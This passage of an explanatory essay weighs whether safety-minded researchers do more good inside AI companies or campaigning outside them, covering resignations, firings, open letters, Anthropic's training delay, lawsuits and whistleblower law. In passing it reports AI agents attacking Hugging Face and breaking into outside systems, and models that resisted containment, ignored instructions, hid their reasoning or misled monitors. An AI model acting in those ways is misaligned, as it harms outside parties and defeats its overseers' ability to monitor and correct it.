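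His decision did not depend on the answer, because he thought a person could do good work even inside a harmful institution. But he wrote that by default an employee strengthens whatever the institution is doing, so people have to judge each exception separately and allow for their own bias. He thought that Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who do safety research at Anthropic, were right to work there. He acknowledged that Anthropic might already employ too many of the people who worry about AI, which would encourage groupthink and leave fewer of them for governments and nonprofits. He had no remedy and wrote that he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

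Carlsmith had published his views on AI for years, so he negotiated terms before joining. Anthropic would have to approve anything he published about his work there. On all other subjects, including AI, he could write what he liked if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, though he would keep the communications staff informally updated. He expected some friction and said that losing the ability to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave. He posted a talk on AI safety that December and an essay on AI and philosophy in January 2026. He could therefore still publish, but neither title suggests criticism of Anthropic, which would have been a harder test of his freedom. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence for the time being, so these companies tolerate some open dissent.

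Carlsmith planned to protect his judgement by staying in touch with people who held other views. He did not rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might be right. He also intended to live so that he could afford to leave or have his shares lose their value.

A commenter called Adam thought this was not enough, and argued that someone who may have to judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but he wanted the money for donations, his family and the freedom to pay for his own projects. He would take the shares for now and reconsider if his influence grew. He also worried that if safety staff were expected to give up their shares, capabilities jobs would pay far more and good researchers would choose those instead. He mentioned that Anthropic could pay safety staff the same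 amount in cash, which could avoid that problem.

Carlsmith wrote the essay partly to limit the credibility he would lend Anthropic by joining. He said that he would probably push harder for regulation than the company did, called its secret non-disparagement agreements bad, and did not see it as his job to defend the company, but he did not promise to speak out whenever he disagreed with it. Most people are less candid about a new employer, but many who hear that a respected philosopher has joined Anthropic will never read an eighteen-minute essay about his reservations.

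One reader called the essay "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused Carlsmith of straining to reach the opposite conclusion. Others replied that he had weighed the same considerations differently. The critic's better point was that Carlsmith could have opposed the companies instead, as a lobbyist, diplomat or public advocate for a treaty to restrain them all. Carlsmith had argued in general terms that insiders can promote restraint too. But he chose not to explain how he had compared this job with his other options, although he said that much of his uncertainty was about that comparison. He therefore did not publicly defend premise 6, that opposition would achieve less, as it applied to his own case.

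The essay says Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race, but it doesn't say under what conditions. Another reader asked what would make dropping out right, and quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that no particular level of capability would settle the matter. He would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his answer would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and competitors to act or just make them laugh.

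That may be a sensible way to run a company, but it gives an employee little protection against gradually changing standards. Carlsmith named a condition about his freedom to write, but none about how dangerous Anthropic's models would have to become.

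## What AI company staff and outside campaigners have achieved

Carlsmith did not say what danger would make him leave Anthropic. In 2024 many of OpenAI's safety staff left the company. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, told Fortune (2024) that summer that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of AGI had gone. He suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it.

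The departures quickly changed one policy by leading to the outcry that ended OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. Kokotajlo had refused to sign one, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. If nobody had heard about his refusal, the company would probably have kept the agreements.

The departures did not protect the safety teams that remained. Later in 2024 OpenAI disbanded a group that assessed whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned because he thought his research could have more impact from outside, according to Coinlive. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company also broke up a team it had created in September 2024 and reassigned its seven employees. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed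 catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Safety staff may gain influence over a product by joining the team that builds it, but they lose a manager whose main job is to argue for their work.

### The letter of July 2026

The month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up development until nobody could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An early list of signatories had 1,171 names. By September more than 1,300 people had signed, according to *Anthropic researcher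 resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

The signatories include Amodei, four of Anthropic's other co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter is weak evidence of what ordinary staff can get from their managers, because some of those managers signed it. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics accused the signatories of seeking rules that would favour their own companies, of being naive about China, and of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The letter's answer to the last complaint is that each company faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman, wanted the companies to start designing ways to slow down together without waiting for the government.

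The White House has since acted on small parts of this agenda. Amodei says it has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its voluntary accord with the companies favours outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. Neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI. The government had other reasons to act, since the summer's attacks had alarmed the public and it was already negotiating with China on wider matters.

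### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and the accusation had over 150 million views within about two days, according to Fortune (2026). He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Forgoing the Anthropic shares makes it harder to accuse him of advertising the dangers of AI to raise the companies' value, as critics often accuse the companies themselves of doing.

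In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He objected to the race itself, because he expected a company under pressure to start skipping oversight steps. Like Zarkesh, he also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. He was warning about where the race was leading and did not reveal any particular misconduct. According to CTech, he argued that governments might eventually need to ban improvements in AI capabilities for a time.

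Two senior colleagues supported Coxon and kept their jobs, so outsiders could no longer dismiss him as one disillusioned employee. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These opinions were not entirely new. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance to a catastrophe in which humanity loses control of AI.

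According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders need little warning from a newcomer, who would instead have to make it easier for them to act on their concerns, for example by finding a cheaper safeguard or helping to negotiate limits that also bind competitors.

Amodei published his first essay on slowing down four days after Coxon resigned. The two events may be connected, but Amodei had already signed the July letter and had probably started on his three-step plan before September. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had also warned in the days before the resignation that AI was entering a frightening phase. The resignation may have brought a larger audience to an argument already under way.

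### OpenAI's politics and three dismissals

Researchers at OpenAI also seem to have affected its lobbying. Curi reports that staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would make AI companies disclose more about their systems and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Less than five weeks before the midterm elections, its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

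An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate, but said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to the political backlash and to scrutiny of safety incidents. Once executives expected some regulation, they had reason to support bills they could accept. A source close to the Trump administration provided better evidence of the researchers' influence by complaining that they had "neutered" OpenAI.

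Even if the researchers caused all of these changes, their counterfactual impact may be small. Legislators might have passed the bills anyway, and another donor may have replaced Brockman's $25 million.

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and says the alleged breach involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. All three had posted about AI safety in the weeks before. On 11 September Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

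A week later the three denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. The letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had until then been "an integral part of working at OpenAI". The three said the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and they feared it would retreat from a recent safety commitment. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denied all of this and called the researchers' conduct a significant breach of trust that had nothing to do with raising concerns.

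In both accounts, contact with outsiders was part of the dispute. They differ on whether the three broke a rule everyone understood or did what OpenAI had previously tolerated. Outsiders cannot tell which is right without knowing what information was exchanged and how the company had treated similar cases. Criticism alone does not seem to have been enough to get people fired. For example, Leo Gao, another OpenAI researcher, had warned of a "deadly race" in his public comment on the July letter.

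In 2024, OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said that the alleged leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. Whatever the truth in each case, a researcher at OpenAI now has reason to be much more careful about asking outsiders for help, which weakens the kind of cooperation that Kendall and Ford had with the staff at Oak Ridge.

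### Anthropic's promise to pause and its six-week delay

After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). These pauses were narrow, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released. That autumn it shelved the launch of another model, Astra 6.1, but that model frequently ignored instructions, so few customers would have wanted it anyway.

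Anthropic had made a more general promise in its original 2023 scaling policy, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It replaced that commitment in February 2026. The new policy still provides for delay when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, until it either has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or has used up its lead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

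This change counts against the case for joining AI companies. Anthropic employed more people who feared AI than perhaps any other builder, yet it gave up its firmest promise under competitive pressure. Without those employees it might have written a weaker policy or none, but nobody can test this.

Nine months later Anthropic did delay a training run, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as explaining that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are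 rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, estimated how much time such measures gain. Lifland (2026) published the estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. One of the measures is a 14-day waiting period that Anthropic is trying out, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

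| Measure | Median delay, as Lifland reports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay of one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI research speeds up | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |

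By this estimate, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or 5 to 7% of its length, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and all these medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The calculation also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If better security stops a less careful developer from stealing the AI model, or if Anthropic learns to align it better, the delay could reduce risk much more than a postponement of two or three days would on its own.

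Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that it was a real pause. One suspected that Anthropic had just finished other pretraining runs and would have spent the time refining those models anyway. Another noted that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress took office. A different reader replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a large sacrifice to make just to mislead people. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Having new shareholders gave Anthropic a reason to avoid delay, but also to reassure regulators.

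It is also unclear how much ordinary staff contributed. Amodei is an insider with the authority to stop, and he had worried about AI's dangers since before he founded the company. Employees who raised concerns may have persuaded him, or he may have reached the decision without them.

### Models that staff do not want to release

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest models. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models were hard to contain in tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some staff think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Some also feel that executives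 have lost touch with how serious the risks are. This appears to conflict with Marks's remark that senior people worry most, but he was describing AI developers in general, and Mills's sources may have had particular executives in mind.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, but warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

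The attack on Hugging Face illustrates Anthropic's point, because the models responsible were unreleased. If staff persuade a company to withhold a model from customers, it may still use that model to develop the next one. Outsiders would then have less chance to study the model, so the staff might have hidden the danger instead of reducing it. An insider who wants to prevent this kind of accident needs influence over training and internal use as well as launches. A Thiokol engineer only had to stop Challenger's launch, because a grounded shuttle could not be used to develop a more dangerous one.

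### What campaigners asked for and what they got

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter, but no company stopped. Elon Musk, who signed it, launched the frontier company xAI four months later.

Protesters have made narrower demands. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to promise publicly that he would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did, but he did not get that promise. By July 2026 the Google researcher Stephanie Chan had named Hassabis, in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, among the AI leaders who had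 publicly supported the ability to slow down. That is a weaker commitment than Trazzi wanted, and there is no evidence that the hunger strike led to it.

Campaigners for state laws have achieved more. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made the largest developers take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI opposed it and more than a hundred employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the milder law that now requires safety plans and incident reports. Companies must obey it even if their leadership or commercial plans change, an advantage over Anthropic's voluntary promises.

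Most of the demands have not yet produced results at the national level. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but Congress has not passed it. Reason, a magazine critical of the bill, reported in November that Casar now wants to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

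Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November. Claims Journal reported that month that they want a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. It may fail, but it shows how opponents can use insiders' statements as evidence, as reactor opponents did with staff memos in the 1972 hearings.

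Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that strong AI laws had become much more likely, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaigners for AI safety therefore deserve little credit for the change of majority, even if they benefit from it. President Trump could still veto any bill.

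Government inquiries put more immediate pressure on companies, because officials can compel them to hand over evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. In October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and the company said the inquiry could bring significant costs and lead to changes in the design of its models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission might open formal investigations of both companies within the month. So far neither inquiry has forced a change in how a model is built or used. The companies' own disclosures about runaway agents probably did more to prompt these inquiries than any campaign.

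### Routes that combine the two

Kokotajlo and Coxon each used knowledge from inside a company to oppose it from outside. People who resign can speak more freely, and their warnings are more credible because they gave up money or a career. But they lose access to new evidence, and each further resignation may attract less attention. In February 2026, several researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Coxon's departure seven months later drew far more notice, perhaps because the summer's attacks had made the danger easier to imagine and senior colleagues agreed with him.

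Staff who want to report a danger without resigning need legal protection. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. California's 2025 law meets part of this request. It protects employees responsible for managing the most severe risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

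The law's special protections may not cover a programmer who has no responsibility for safety, and they do not cover disclosures to journalists or private evaluators. An employee who shares documents with an outside safety group could still lose their job, whatever the documents show. The law is also better suited to evidence of a specific danger than to a general fear such as Coxon's, that competition will make a company careless in future.

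Outside evaluators can work inside a company without depending on it for a salary. In September, Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and it has since begun working with some. METR had already shown how useful this access could be in November, when, after examining internal data, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had reached a threshold in its safety policy for such acceleration. The company attributed this decision to what it expected from future models, so METR's findings may not have influenced it.

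An employee who contradicted the company in public would have risked much more than METR did. But Anthropic controlled which evidence METR could publish, and could end the arrangement because it was voluntary. Evaluators also have no authority to stop a training run. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and agrees with him that the government should be able to block dangerous training as well as releases. With both measures, an evaluator's warning would reach someone with the power to act on it, as a reactor inspector's does.

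### Why results are hard to attribute

Almost all the changes in the second half of 2026 came after the summer's break-ins. They frightened staff, gave campaigners an example, embarrassed executives and drew in regulators at about the same time. Any one of these groups might therefore look influential simply because it was active when the others also wanted change.

A fair test of whether worried insiders help would compare similar companies with different numbers of them. OpenAI lost many safety staff in 2024, Anthropic gained some of them, including Leike, and OpenAI later had the more severe incident. This fits the view that insiders help, but the companies also differ in their leaders, products and testing methods, and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems too. If more of Anthropic's staff had gone into government instead, both companies might have faced stricter rules.

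Publicity also distorts the comparison. A lawsuit or hunger strike is visible even when it achieves nothing, but the public may never hear about an engineer who fixes a flaw, or about one who raises the same flaw and gives up. Companies can choose which internal successes to announce, so the known cases may not be typical.

The two routes also affect each other. Suppose campaigners made some regulation look inevitable, and OpenAI's researchers then persuaded the company to support an auditing bill. If the bill needed both groups, each could truthfully say the bill would have failed without them, but giving both full credit would count the same result twice. An engineer choosing between the routes could not learn from the bill's success how much one more person would add to either.

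Many of these efforts are also only months old, so it may be too early to judge them. In November 1974, Fowler asked the government to retire or refit Sandia's old weapons. Three years later, his letter had not made any of them safer.
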